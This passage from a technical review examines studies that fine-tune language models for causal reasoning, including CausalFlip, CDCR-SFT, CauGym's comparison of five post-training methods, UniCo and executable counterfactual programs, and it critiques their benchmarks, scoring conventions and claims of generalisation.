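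*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports the highest later score, 93.2, for GLM-5.1, an open reasoning model. In its method, the model proposes several candidate graphs, and a separate program picks a question to which the graphs imply different answers, such as whether B would change if someone set the value of A. The model answers, and the program multiplies each graph's probability by 0.9 if the graph matches the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't. If two graphs start out equally likely, one answer that matches only the first moves them to 90% and 10%, and a second such answer moves them to about 99% and 1%.

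GLM-5.1 scored only 34.2 when asked directly. This is surprisingly low, since o3-mini had reached 66.28 with a single prompt a year earlier, so part of the improvement may be due to a weak direct prompt. The method's score of 93.2 is also hard to explain. In the second example above, the correct answer is "invalid" because the correlations do not determine whether C would change if someone set A. A procedure that settles on one graph should accept too many claims in such cases. Roy and Parbhoo also describe a test set of 7,524 questions, whereas the original has 1,162, so their score may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

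They also argue that fine-tuning on this task must fail as graphs grow. Their theorem concerns two inputs to a model that are almost identical:

difference in score ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

Here δ measures how much the model's internal representations of the two inputs differ, κ limits the size of these representations, and B limits the size of the weights that turn them into a score. A description of 24 variables contains hundreds of statements, of which one or two may decide the answer. As descriptions get longer, δ approaches 0, and so does the largest possible difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The proof assumes that fine-tuning hardly changes the representations themselves, so the theorem doesn't cover training that does change them. It is an open question whether the assumption holds for a model trained on a million examples.

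In their experiment, RoBERTa-Large trained on 1.3 million questions about larger graphs was right 69.7% of the time with 7 to 10 variables and 35.1% with 21 to 24. Every claim in this test was invalid, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The fine-tuned model therefore accepted a larger share of invalid claims as the graphs grew, but the test does not measure how well it could tell valid claims from invalid ones.

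### Training on one question and testing on its opposite

Jin and colleagues' models learned to give a verdict without writing out any steps. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) compared training on answers alone with training on reasoning steps, using a test designed to penalise memorisation. Each pair of questions concerns the same three events. In one pair, the questions are whether higher umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no) and whether the monsoon season will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that associates the events with the answer it saw in training will get the test question wrong.

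Half of the pairs have a different causal structure, which swaps the answers. For instance, typing practice increases typing speed, and a city's budget week affects neither. Without such pairs, a model could learn that the answer to one type of question is always no. The benchmark has 1,000 test questions each on confounders, chains and colliders. Wang and colleagues trained one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

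| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Gradually masked steps | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning steps after an irrelevant prefix | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Gradually masked steps after an irrelevant prefix | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

Training on answers alone barely helped, while adding reasoning steps raised accuracy on the confounder questions by 37 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on the steps makes the model rely on causal structure. However, the steps also make memorisation more useful. In the template used to write the steps for pairs like the one about umbrellas, no causal path leads from the first event to the second, and adjusting for the third closes the backdoor path. This is true for both questions in the pair. A model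 that memorised the step for umbrellas, traffic jams and the monsoon would therefore have the right starting point for the test question, whereas a model that memorised only the answer would have the wrong one.

The 89.2% may thus show that the model can remember a causal structure from training and use it to answer a different question. This is part of what causal consistency requires, but working out the structure of events that did not appear in training is a different ability, and testing it would require new events. Because the questions do not state the causal graph, the model would have to rely on what it knows about the world to answer questions about new events.

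The masking method changes which words count in training. At first the model learns to write all the reasoning steps. As training goes on, the scoring ignores more and more words from the beginning of the steps, until mainly the answer counts:

loss at step t = −Σₖ₍ₖ>ᵣ₍ₜ₎₎ log p(sₖ | question, earlier words) − log p(answer | question, steps)

Here sₖ is the k-th token (a word or part of a word) in the reasoning, and r(t) is the number of tokens masked at training step t. Wang and colleagues describe this as internalising the reasoning. But the masked tokens remain in the training text, so the model can still read them when it learns to predict the answer.

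To test reliance on wording, they put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on the full steps and 9.2 points for the model trained with masking. They take the smaller drop as evidence that masking reduces dependence on wording. But masking removes words from the beginning first, so the masked model soon stopped learning to write the irrelevant passage, while the other model continued. This could explain the difference even if both models learned causal structure equally well.

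### Which causal relations carry over after training?

Hüyük and colleagues trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, on some causal relations in a problem and tested it on others in the same problem. They compared several ways of training it on factual and counterfactual questions. The supervised training used answers that began with the correct yes or no. In preference training, the model wrote several answers to each question, and direct preference optimisation made the correct ones more likely relative to the incorrect ones.

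Their third method, causal consistency feedback, uses the same algorithm but judges answers in pairs. The model answers the factual and the counterfactual question in one dialogue. Together, its answers imply four labels (necessity, sufficiency and their "absent" counterparts), and it gets a point for each correct label. A wrong factual answer therefore counts more against the model than a wrong counterfactual one, as it does in the inconsistency rates.

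They first tried the methods on a version of the candy party puzzle where Anna's happiness can affect Dave's. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that type of question but did not lower the sufficiency inconsistency rate. Supervised training on both types lowered that rate but did not reduce counterfactual errors. Causal consistency feedback substantially improved all three measures.

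They then moved to three more practical problems: the choice of treatment for breast cancer, the detection of faults on power lines, and a problem from GSM8K. The table shows the average inconsistency rate relative to the model before training, so 0.50 means half as much inconsistency and a value above 1 means training made the model more inconsistent.

| Relation in the test | Factual only, supervised | Both types, supervised | Both types, preferences | Consistency feedback |
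|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation as in training | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A → C, after A → B and B → C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B → C, after A → B and A → C | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A → B, after A → C and B → C | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Under supervised training, counterfactual examples lower the rate from 0.73 to 0.44 on the relation that the model trained on. Judging the answers in pairs adds a smaller improvement. Consistency feedback gives the lowest rate only in the last two rows, and it gives the highest rate in the second row.

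Hüyük and colleagues describe the fourth row as inductive generalisation, because the model combines two links into a chain, and the last two rows as deductive. A simpler description fits all six rows: training helped when the tested outcome had also been the outcome in training (the first, third, fourth and fifth rows), and helped little or did harm when the outcome was new. The model may have learned to work out particular outcomes, such as whether Dave is happy, without learning a general method for following causes to their effects.

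The candy puzzle fits this description less well, because training with a new cause and the same effect did not improve the sufficiency rate, while combining two links worked best. Deducing B → C from A → B and A → C was also virtually impossible if A affected C directly as well as through B. This failure is understandable, because if a drug lowers blood pressure and the risk of a stroke, but also prevents strokes in some other way, we cannot tell from these two effects how much the lower blood pressure contributed. In the practical problems, each average covers only the problems where the researchers could test that relation, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

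### Training a model to write the graph first

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) train models to write out a causal graph before reasoning about a question. They call the method causal-DAG construction and reasoning with supervised fine-tuning (CDCR-SFT). A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.

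One of their examples, taken from CLadder, concerns a couple's alarm clock. Whether the husband sets it influences whether the wife does, and both influence whether it rings. Does the husband's action make the alarm more likely to ring, apart from its influence on the wife? A correct response in the format of CDCR-SFT has three parts:

1. The graph: husband → wife, husband → alarm, wife → alarm.
2. The reasoning. When the husband doesn't set the alarm, the wife sets it 74% of the time. If her behaviour stayed the same, his setting it would raise the chance of ringing from 54% to 86% when she sets it too, and from 8% to 41% when she doesn't. The average increase is 0.74 × 0.32 + 0.26 × 0.33, or about 32 percentage points.
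3. The answer: yes.

To produce the training examples, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 questions from CLadder together with the correct graphs, and kept the responses whose final answers were correct. This left 6,357 examples, which they expanded to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows. They also mixed in 10,000 general instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

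Checking only the final answer misses faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. For example, in CLadder's own solution to the alarm question, which Li and colleagues reprint, the last line combines the wrong probabilities. The sum as written is 0.44, but the solution gives the correct total of 0.32.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,906 CLadder questions whose graphs and stories Li and colleagues kept out of training. The first column gives the highest accuracy among five prompting methods.

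| Model | Best prompt | Trained on answers only | CDCR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 |

Llama improved most on counterfactual questions, where its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.1%. The advantage of training on written solutions over training on answers alone ranged from 3 points for Baichuan2 to 25 for Mistral. As on CausalFlip, most of the models learned much more from written solutions than from answers.

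Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the causal graph, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of the graph from that of the reasoning that follows it. That would require also training models on written solutions without a graph. The reasoning may matter more. CLadder questions state every arrow in words, so writing the graph is mostly copying. GPT-4o mini already gave Llama's graphs an average quality score of 8.49 before training, compared with 9.56 after. In the sample of GPT-4o's failures described earlier, only 3 of 50 began with a mistake in the graph.

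The same program also generated the training and test questions, so a model can learn patterns specific to CLadder. On WIQA, a test about the effects of changes to everyday and natural processes, CDCR-SFT raised Llama's accuracy only from 52.4% to 55.7%. With 212 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

### Learning a causal world from observations

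In all these experiments, the models already knew a great deal about the world or received the facts they needed in the question. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) tests whether a model can learn a causal system from training examples and reason about it later. The researchers invent a world with a known causal graph, in which a true-or-false rule determines each variable from its causes. They turn observations of this world into text, fine-tune language models on that text, and then ask the models to make simple predictions and answer associational and interventional questions.

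The models learned the individual rules. They could also handle changes in how often situations occurred, provided the training data included some examples from the new distribution. But they struggled to combine rules into new causal chains, deal with scenarios with a new structure, and apply what they had learned in one task to a related one. The study concludes that the models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole world.

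Suppose a lamp lights up if the switch is on and the fuse is intact, and a sensor beeps if the lamp is lit or the door is open. A model could learn from examples to predict the lamp from the switch and the fuse, and the beep from the lamp and the door. If it had learned the causal structure, it could also predict how removing the fuse would affect the beep. If it had learned two separate rules that it couldn't connect, it would fail, even though those rules are enough to work out the answer.

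This seems to conflict with the results of Hüyük and colleagues, whose models did well on A → C after training on A → B and B → C. But their questions describe the whole system each time, so the model can read the rules for both links in the prompt. In the synthetic worlds, it has to recall the rules from training and connect them. Some failures on interventional questions may also be due to the training data, since a model trained only on observations may lack the information to choose between several causal graphs that fit those observations equally well. Missing information does not explain the difficulty with new chains when the model has already learned the rule for every link.

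## Do reinforcement learning and more varied training data make the gains transfer?

Models trained to imitate solutions often lose much of their improvement when the questions change. Models trained with reinforcement learning find their own solutions and keep much more of their improvement when questions are reworded, provided they can already solve some of the problems. More varied training questions also help the gains transfer to tests that other researchers built.

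### Five ways to train one model

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared five methods of teaching a small model to calculate causal effects. Its dataset, CauGym, covers seven quantities, which the table explains using the example of a drug that may prevent strokes, partly by lowering blood pressure.

| Quantity | Question about the drug |
|---|---|
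| Average treatment effect | How much would the risk of a stroke change if everyone took the drug instead of no one? |
| Controlled direct effect | How much would it change if doctors also kept everyone's blood pressure at one fixed level? |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | How much did the drug change the risk for the people who took it? |
| Natural direct effect | How much would the drug change the risk if each person's blood pressure stayed as it would be without the drug? |
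| Natural indirect effect | How much would the risk change if nobody took the drug but each person's blood pressure became what it would be with the drug? |
| Probability of necessity | Of the people who took the drug and had no stroke, how many would have had one without it? |
| Probability of sufficiency | Of the people who did not take it and had a stroke, how many would have avoided it with the drug? |

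For the last two, the answer in CauGym is a lower or upper bound because, as with the severely ill patients described earlier, the probabilities do not determine a single value.

A program draws a random graph of ten true-or-false variables, sets the probabilities and computes the answer. Each variable's name is either meaningful or a random four-letter string. Each question lists the arrows and the probabilities needed to solve it, names the quantity in one line, and then asks about it in ordinary words. The model must reply with a number to four decimal places, usually with a yes or no.

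Chen and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning. They then continued its training in five ways, using 3,500 questions each time:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated solutions that the full DeepSeek-R1 had written after seeing the correct steps.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the model learned from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. DPO compares them in pairs, while KTO judges each one separately.
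- In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model wrote its own solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers in the required format. (Chen and colleagues also count DPO and KTO as reinforcement learning, but here the term means only PPO and GRPO.)

GRPO has the model write several solutions to the same question. Training then makes a solution more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. Suppose one solution out of four is right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO instead uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

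The next table shows accuracy in per cent on CaLM, a 2024 benchmark on which CauGym was modelled, and on five altered sets of CaLM questions. The GRPO averages for rephrased questions and for questions that do not name the quantity come from scores that OpenCausaLab, the group behind CauGym, published with the trained model.

| Training | CaLM | Rephrased | Quantity not named | Confounder present | Useless facts added | Needed facts removed |
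|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 51.0 | 47.0 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| DPO and KTO, average | 54.9 | 48.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.2 | 39.5 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 88.0 | 90.2 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 86.5 |

PPO scored 1 to 8 points lower than GRPO. The comparison keeps the number of questions the same but not the amount of computation, and reinforcement learning needs more computation because the model keeps writing new solutions.

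The methods differ most when the question no longer names the quantity. The score drops 30.7 points with supervised fine-tuning, but an average of only 3.2 with PPO and GRPO. By Chen and colleagues' classification, the supervised model misidentified the quantity in only about 1% of its answers. In about 32% it failed to find the right variables to adjust for, up from 19% on the ordinary CaLM questions. In about 15% its output was anomalous, for example because it repeated itself, up from 3%. Close to half of the drop therefore comes from malformed responses, which are not necessarily causal errors. With GRPO, the model failed to find the right variables in only about 3% of its answers on CaLM.

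The result also holds for other models. In this table, the Qwen and Llama models are small versions of DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives accuracy on CaLM, then accuracy when the question does not name the quantity.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 → 26.6 | 51.1 → 47.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.3 → 27.4 | 58.5 → 50.9 |
| Llama 8B | 56.0 → 31.5 | 86.1 → 84.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.2 → 39.5 | 93.5 → 90.2 |
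| Qwen 32B | 72.7 → 50.9 | 91.6 → 87.1 |

But reinforcement learning does not guarantee this robustness. Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO training of the 14B model without the format reward, which is given for presenting the reasoning in the required format. The model still scored 94.1% on CaLM, but only 65.1% when the question did not name the quantity, a drop almost as large as under supervised fine-tuning. They call the effect of removing this reward marginal, which is true of every test except this one. In another run, they kept the format reward but left out the training questions with four-letter names. The model then scored 89.1% on CaLM and 52.7% when the question did not name the quantity.

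### How different are the tests from the training questions?

The altered tests still use CaLM's seven quantities and its method of building graphs, as do CauGym's training questions. The high scores show that GRPO's gains hold when the wording changes, but not that they extend to other kinds of causal problem.

The confounder test comes closest to testing whether a model has learned the method, because all its questions require the backdoor formula, whereas many CaLM questions have no confounder. The model trained with GRPO scored 86.5% on this test, but only 57.2% on natural direct effects. Questions normally list only the probabilities that the solution needs, which hints at the formula. The model does not seem to depend much on this hint, since it lost only 1.5 points when Chen and colleagues added two probabilities that weren't needed.

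The test on questions with needed facts removed is less informative. The prompt includes an instruction to output "LACK_CONDITION" if the question does not give enough information, and every question in the set lacks something, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. The GRPO model had not trained on such questions, so its 86.5% does show that it could decline to calculate. Testing whether it can tell complete questions from incomplete ones would require mixing the two under the same instruction.

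Chen and colleagues also tested the GRPO model on three other benchmarks and compared it with the same model before any training on CauGym. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, which tests reading causal graphs, and from 80.3% to 80.5% on the easy version of CausalProbe, which asks about causes in news stories. On CaLM, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 93.5%. The gain therefore shrinks quickly as the questions become less like the training data. The training did not harm performance in mathematics, where the average on three tests went from 72.7% to 72.9%.

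### Does strict scoring make untrained models look worse?

The model trained with GRPO scored 93.5% on CaLM, compared with 57.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1, 55.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 44.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, scored only 5.9%. Only exact matches count as correct, so a model that reasons well can fail by rounding too early or using the wrong format.

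Qwen3-235B's score is probably of this kind. It scored 0.4% on questions about average treatment effects, where the other large models scored between 57% and 84%, yet 23% on natural direct effects, which are harder. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, measured 59.3% for the far smaller Qwen3-4B on a broader selection of CaLM questions. Although the two selections differ, a lack of causal ability is unlikely to explain why the larger model scored so much lower.

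The scoring of effects on the treated is also questionable. In CauGym's example, 43.58% of people with low traffic congestion have a high value for "appearance", compared with 5.11% of those with high congestion. The question is whether people with low congestion would have been more likely to have a high value if their congestion had been high. They would have been less likely, so the answer should be no, but the answer key gives yes, with an effect of 0.3847. That number is the actual probability minus the counterfactual one, which is how this effect is usually defined, but the question reverses the comparison.

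A CaLM question that Dai and colleagues reprint has the same problem. It asks whether a low job title would have been more likely if income had been lower. Lower income would have raised the probability from 30.18% to 65.64%, but the answer key gives −0.3546, which has the wrong sign.

A trained model can learn this convention from examples, but an untrained model that answers the question as worded is marked wrong. The untrained models all scored 32% or less on this quantity, while the model trained with GRPO scored 90%. The convention may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on the rephrased questions, since the rephrased congestion question asks whether the probability would be reduced, which makes "yes" correct.

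Even so, the convention accounts for little of the overall gap. Without the effect on the treated, o3's average would rise only to 59.7%, still 34 points below GRPO's. Strict scoring also cannot explain why GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, because both models had the same warm-up and learned the same format. The supervised model made almost no arithmetic errors and mostly failed by adjusting for the wrong variables.

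It is harder to say how much of the total improvement reflects better causal reasoning. The warm-up alone raised the 14B model's accuracy from 27.2% to 51.0%, and most of that gain came from necessity and sufficiency. Accuracy on necessity rose from 1.4% to 78.8%. The model may have learned the formulas for the bounds or how to report them. Scores with a looser tolerance, or separate scores for the yes/no answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

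### Does training on one level help with the others?

CauGym mixes interventions and counterfactuals in training. Lu and colleagues instead trained models on one level at a time and tested them on all three. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and 8,000 training questions per level. Each question gives the complete causal model. Only the models trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) wrote out their reasoning before answering.

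The table gives percentage accuracy on questions where the stated observation or intervention measurably changed the answer. In the rows marked "nothing", the untrained model got the same prompt as the trained ones, so it could write out its reasoning in the reinforcement learning columns but not in the supervised ones.

| Tested on | Trained on | 32B, reinforcement | 32B, supervised | 7B, reinforcement | 7B, supervised |
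|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | nothing | 89.4 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 14.3 |
| Interventions | interventions | 97.4 | 69.8 | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| Interventions | associations | 97.5 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 60.7 |
| Interventions | counterfactuals | 96.4 | 70.2 | 86.3 | 60.1 |
| Associations | nothing | 58.7 | 31.7 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| Associations | associations | 78.0 | 48.0 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| Associations | interventions | 74.1 | 46.0 | 39.7 | 34.7 |
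| Associations | counterfactuals | 74.1 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 |
| Counterfactuals | nothing | 11.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Counterfactuals | counterfactuals | 16.4 | 18.1 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactuals | interventions | 16.6 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Counterfactuals | associations | 18.1 | 11.4 | 14.7 | 9.6 |

For the 32B model, reinforcement learning on any level improved performance on interventions and associations almost as much as training on the level being tested. The 7B model's gains transferred well to interventions but only partly to associations, which need more calculation in this setting.

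Much of reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes from letting the model write out its reasoning. When it did so, the 32B model got 89.4% of the interventions right even before training, more than the supervised model did after training. CauGym compares the two training methods more fairly, because its supervised model also learned from written solutions, and reinforcement learning still scored 23 points higher.

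The supervised models kept up on easy questions. When only one or two variables mattered for an intervention, the 32B models scored 100% with reinforcement learning and 99.7% with supervised fine-tuning. When five or more mattered, the scores fell to 85.6% and 22.1%. A model that answers immediately can read a probability off a table, but it has little opportunity to combine many probabilities. When Lu and colleagues accepted roughly correct answers, the supervised models' scores rose, so these models had often learned to estimate without calculating exactly.

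When models were trained on counterfactual questions and tested on them, reinforcement learning did no better than supervised fine-tuning at any model size. None of the 7B or 32B models in the table got more than about 18% of the counterfactual questions right. CauGym's high scores on counterfactual quantities do not contradict this, because its questions require simpler calculations. In the congestion example, the answer is the difference between two probabilities given in the question, and the bounds for necessity and sufficiency come from short formulas. Lu and colleagues' questions require the model to update the noise terms of a ten-variable system and then recalculate the outcome (see the discussion of why counterfactual questions are harder).

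The training questions may also have required little counterfactual reasoning. Lu and colleagues removed the counterfactual test questions in which the observation or intervention made no measurable difference, which left only 712 of 8,000. On the full set, the 32B model scored 73.3% with reinforcement learning and 59.2% with supervised fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning helped with questions labelled counterfactual, but mainly with those a model could answer while ignoring the observation or the intervention. If the training set had a similar mix, a model could have earned most of the rewards without counterfactual reasoning. This could also explain why training on counterfactuals improved scores on the other two levels so much.

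### Which mistakes does reinforcement learning remove?

Lu and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to check 80 solutions per level before and after training for derivation errors, such as dropping a dependency between variables or treating an intervention as an observation. These errors became much less common in the 7B and 32B models, as did copying and arithmetic mistakes. In a small check, the first author agreed with o4-mini on 25 of 30 judgments about errors.

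After reinforcement learning, the larger models (7B and 32B) also more often calculated probabilities one variable at a time instead of summing over every combination of variables, especially when many variables mattered. Suppose ten true-or-false variables form a chain and we want the probability that the last is true. Summing over every combination of the other nine means adding up 512 products. Working out the probability of the second variable from the first, then the third from the second, and so on, takes only 18 products. Lu and colleagues suggest that the long sums produced more errors and therefore earned fewer rewards.

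Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the 3B model. Before training, the model usually attempted the calculation but rarely got it right. After training, it often stated an answer without calculating. When trained and tested on the same level, it scored 50.0% on interventions, 26.3% on associations and 7.0% on counterfactuals, compared with 56.4%, 36.0% and 10.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The shift away from calculation is what one would expect from GRPO, because careful calculation that hardly ever leads to the right answer receives no more reward than a guess and so is not reinforced.

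A warm-up can help by giving the model some correct solutions to build on, as CauGym's did for necessity and sufficiency. But it may not be enough for a weak model. CauGym's Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B reached only 51.1% and 58.5% on CaLM after each was trained with GRPO.

### Training on eighteen kinds of question

Dai and colleagues kept supervised fine-tuning but changed the training data. Their dataset, UniCo, has 66,603 training examples and covers 18 types of question, six at each of Pearl's levels. Thirteen types ask for a probability or an effect. The other five ask only about the graph, such as whether adjusting for certain variables would block every backdoor path. The researchers also reduced the share of questions that a model could solve with a lower-level calculation.

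The questions that involve probabilities come in symbolic, code and story forms. The symbolic form lists the arrows and probabilities. The code form is a short Python function that draws the variables at random in causal order, and its input overwrites the treatment.

One story is about a research aircraft that carries a sensor on 12.9% of its flights. The sensor affects both whether the crew uses a dust collector and whether the flight produces useful data. Without the sensor, the chance of useful data is 71.6% if the crew leaves the collector unused and 56.4% if they use it. With the sensor, the figures are 63.3% and 72.8%. Using the collector therefore changes the chance of useful data by 0.871 × (56.4 − 71.6) + 0.129 × (72.8 − 63.3), or about −12 percentage points. The story also includes irrelevant figures for how often the crew uses the collector in different circumstances. Qwen3-8B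 included these in its calculation and found an increase of 10.8 points. After training on UniCo, it gave the right answer.

On UniCo's own test questions, training raised accuracy from 24.2% to 51.2% for Qwen3-4B, from 25.1% to 53.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 24.4% to 38.2% for Olmo-3-7B. Even on familiar kinds of question, the trained models still got about half or more of the answers wrong.

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on symbolic questions, 19.8% on stories and 16.1% on code. The symbolic score is higher partly because only the symbolic set includes questions about graphs alone, which are easier. The published figures imply a symbolic score of about 28% without them. The remaining gap suggests inconsistency, because a causally consistent model should give the same answer to the same problem in any form. Dai and colleagues could have measured this directly by comparing the model's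 three answers to each problem, but they report only average accuracy.

Training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples of a single form raised accuracy by 20.4 points on that form but by only 7.6 points on the other two. Training it on 5,000 examples of mixed forms and levels raised accuracy by 23.7 points on average. Models trained on a single form or level gained less, averaging 19.2 points, even on the form or level they had trained on. At least on UniCo's own questions, the benefit of variety therefore does not come only from having more data.

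### Seven outside benchmarks

Dai and colleagues then compared UniCo with the training data from CauGym and CDCR, the graph-first method that Li and colleagues developed from CLadder questions. They fine-tuned the same models on each dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Scores are F1 for Com², executable counterfactuals and Corr2Cause, and percentage accuracy for the others.

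| Benchmark | Untrained | CDCR data | CauGym data | UniCo data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH, everyday causal judgments | 46.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 55.2 |
| Com², commonsense scenarios | 72.9 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| CaLM | 59.3 | 46.3 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| CLadder | 71.2 | 82.0 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| Executable counterfactuals | 59.3 | 32.4 | 58.6 | 76.7 |
| Corr2Cause | 32.3 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| CounterBench | 67.6 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 73.2 |
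| Average | 58.4 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 68.1 |

Training on the CDCR data raised the score on CLadder by almost 11 points, but some of the test questions were also in the training set. On executable counterfactuals, which ask about the inputs and outputs of short programs, the score fell from 59.3 to 32.4, so the CLadder gain alone would have been a misleading measure of the model's causal reasoning. One possible reason for the fall is that CLadder's answers are all yes or no, so a model that trains on them for long may get worse at working out values. The score also fell on CaLM, which includes many numerical questions, and this fits the explanation.

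Training on UniCo also gave the best average for Qwen3-8B (68.7, compared with 59.6 untrained) and Olmo-3-7B (62.0, compared with 56.8). But on CounterBench, Olmo scored 77.1% after training on the CDCR data and 59.5% after training on UniCo, which was barely better than no training.

The comparison favours UniCo in that the other two datasets are much smaller. Dai and colleagues repeated them until every model had trained for the same number of steps, so the models saw each UniCo example twice but must have seen each CauGym example at least 19 times, which encourages memorisation. The experiment with 5,000 examples avoids this problem, but it used only UniCo's own test questions. The results on the outside benchmarks therefore don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more distinct examples.

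Some of the gain may also come from learning to write longer solutions. The Qwen models answered with their built-in reasoning turned off, and UniCo's training solutions, written by larger models, could be up to 8,192 tokens long. When Clarke and colleagues tested OpenAI models on CLadder, turning on built-in reasoning raised scores by 9 to 15 points without any causal training. A comparison with Qwen3's reasoning turned on would show how much UniCo adds beyond built-in reasoning. Dai and colleagues also report that training on UniCo makes the written reasoning more faithful (see the section on whether the written reasoning determines the answer).

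### Do the results for CauGym and UniCo conflict?

Chen and colleagues present their model as generalising well, but in Dai and colleagues' comparison, the CauGym data raised Qwen3-4B's average by less than 2 points. However, Dai and colleagues used CauGym's questions only for supervised fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues had already found to be far less robust than GRPO. Because Dai and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, their results provide some evidence about CauGym's data but little about its best training method.

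The two studies' results are closer on benchmarks outside CaLM. GRPO gained 14 points on CLadder, 4 on CLEAR and almost none on CausalProbe. CLadder tests several of the same causal effects as CauGym, so even the 14-point gain is not evidence of broad transfer. The model also started from a low score on CLadder, and the 71.9% it reached with GRPO is about the same as Qwen3-4B's score without any causal training, although differences in prompts and scoring make this a rough comparison.

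Dai and colleagues say that models trained on data like CauGym's overfit to the benchmark it came from. Their results for Qwen3-4B only weakly support this. Training on CauGym's data improved the model's score on CaLM more than on any other benchmark except Corr2Cause, but training on UniCo's data raised the CaLM score by nearly twice as much. The CaLM questions in their test cover more quantities than the seven in CauGym, so CauGym's narrow coverage is a simpler explanation for the smaller gain than overfitting.

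To separate the effects of the method and the data, someone would have to train the same model on both datasets with both methods and test all four versions on the seven benchmarks. UniCo's questions suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. CauGym's experiments suggest that combining the two would help, since the GRPO model trained without four-letter names lost 36 points when the question did not name the quantity.

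## Why are counterfactual questions harder than interventional ones?

A counterfactual question is about something that has already happened, so answering it may require inferring circumstances that nobody recorded. Language models often fail at this step, called abduction, even when they can correctly predict the effects of a change. But many test questions worded as counterfactuals have no hidden circumstances to infer, so a high score on them is not evidence that a model can do abduction.

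### A program with a hidden input

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use short computer programs to separate the two kinds of question. Here is a simplified version of one of their programs, where x is an input and r is a whole number from 2 to 8:

```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        output x + r
    else:
        output r * x
else:
    output r - x
```

Suppose someone ran the program with x = 16 and r = 6, and the output was 96. What would the output have been with x = 20? Since we know r, we can ignore the first run and calculate 6 × 20 = 120. The question is worded as a counterfactual, but it only requires running the program on new inputs.

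Suppose we don't know r. The output of 96 can't be 16 + r, because r would have to be 80. It must be r × 16, so r was 6. If we keep r at 6 and change x to 20, the output is again 120. Without the first run, we could only say that the output would be one of seven numbers between 22 and 160.

Sometimes several hidden values fit the observed output. If the program output the remainder after dividing its result by 5, and x = 16 gave 3, then r could have been 2 or 8, because the results, 18 and 128, both leave a remainder of 3. With x = 20 the output would have been 2 or 0, and a complete answer lists both. Vashishtha and colleagues included a remainder step in their training programs. Their exact-match score requires the whole set of answers, while their F1 score gives credit for part of it.

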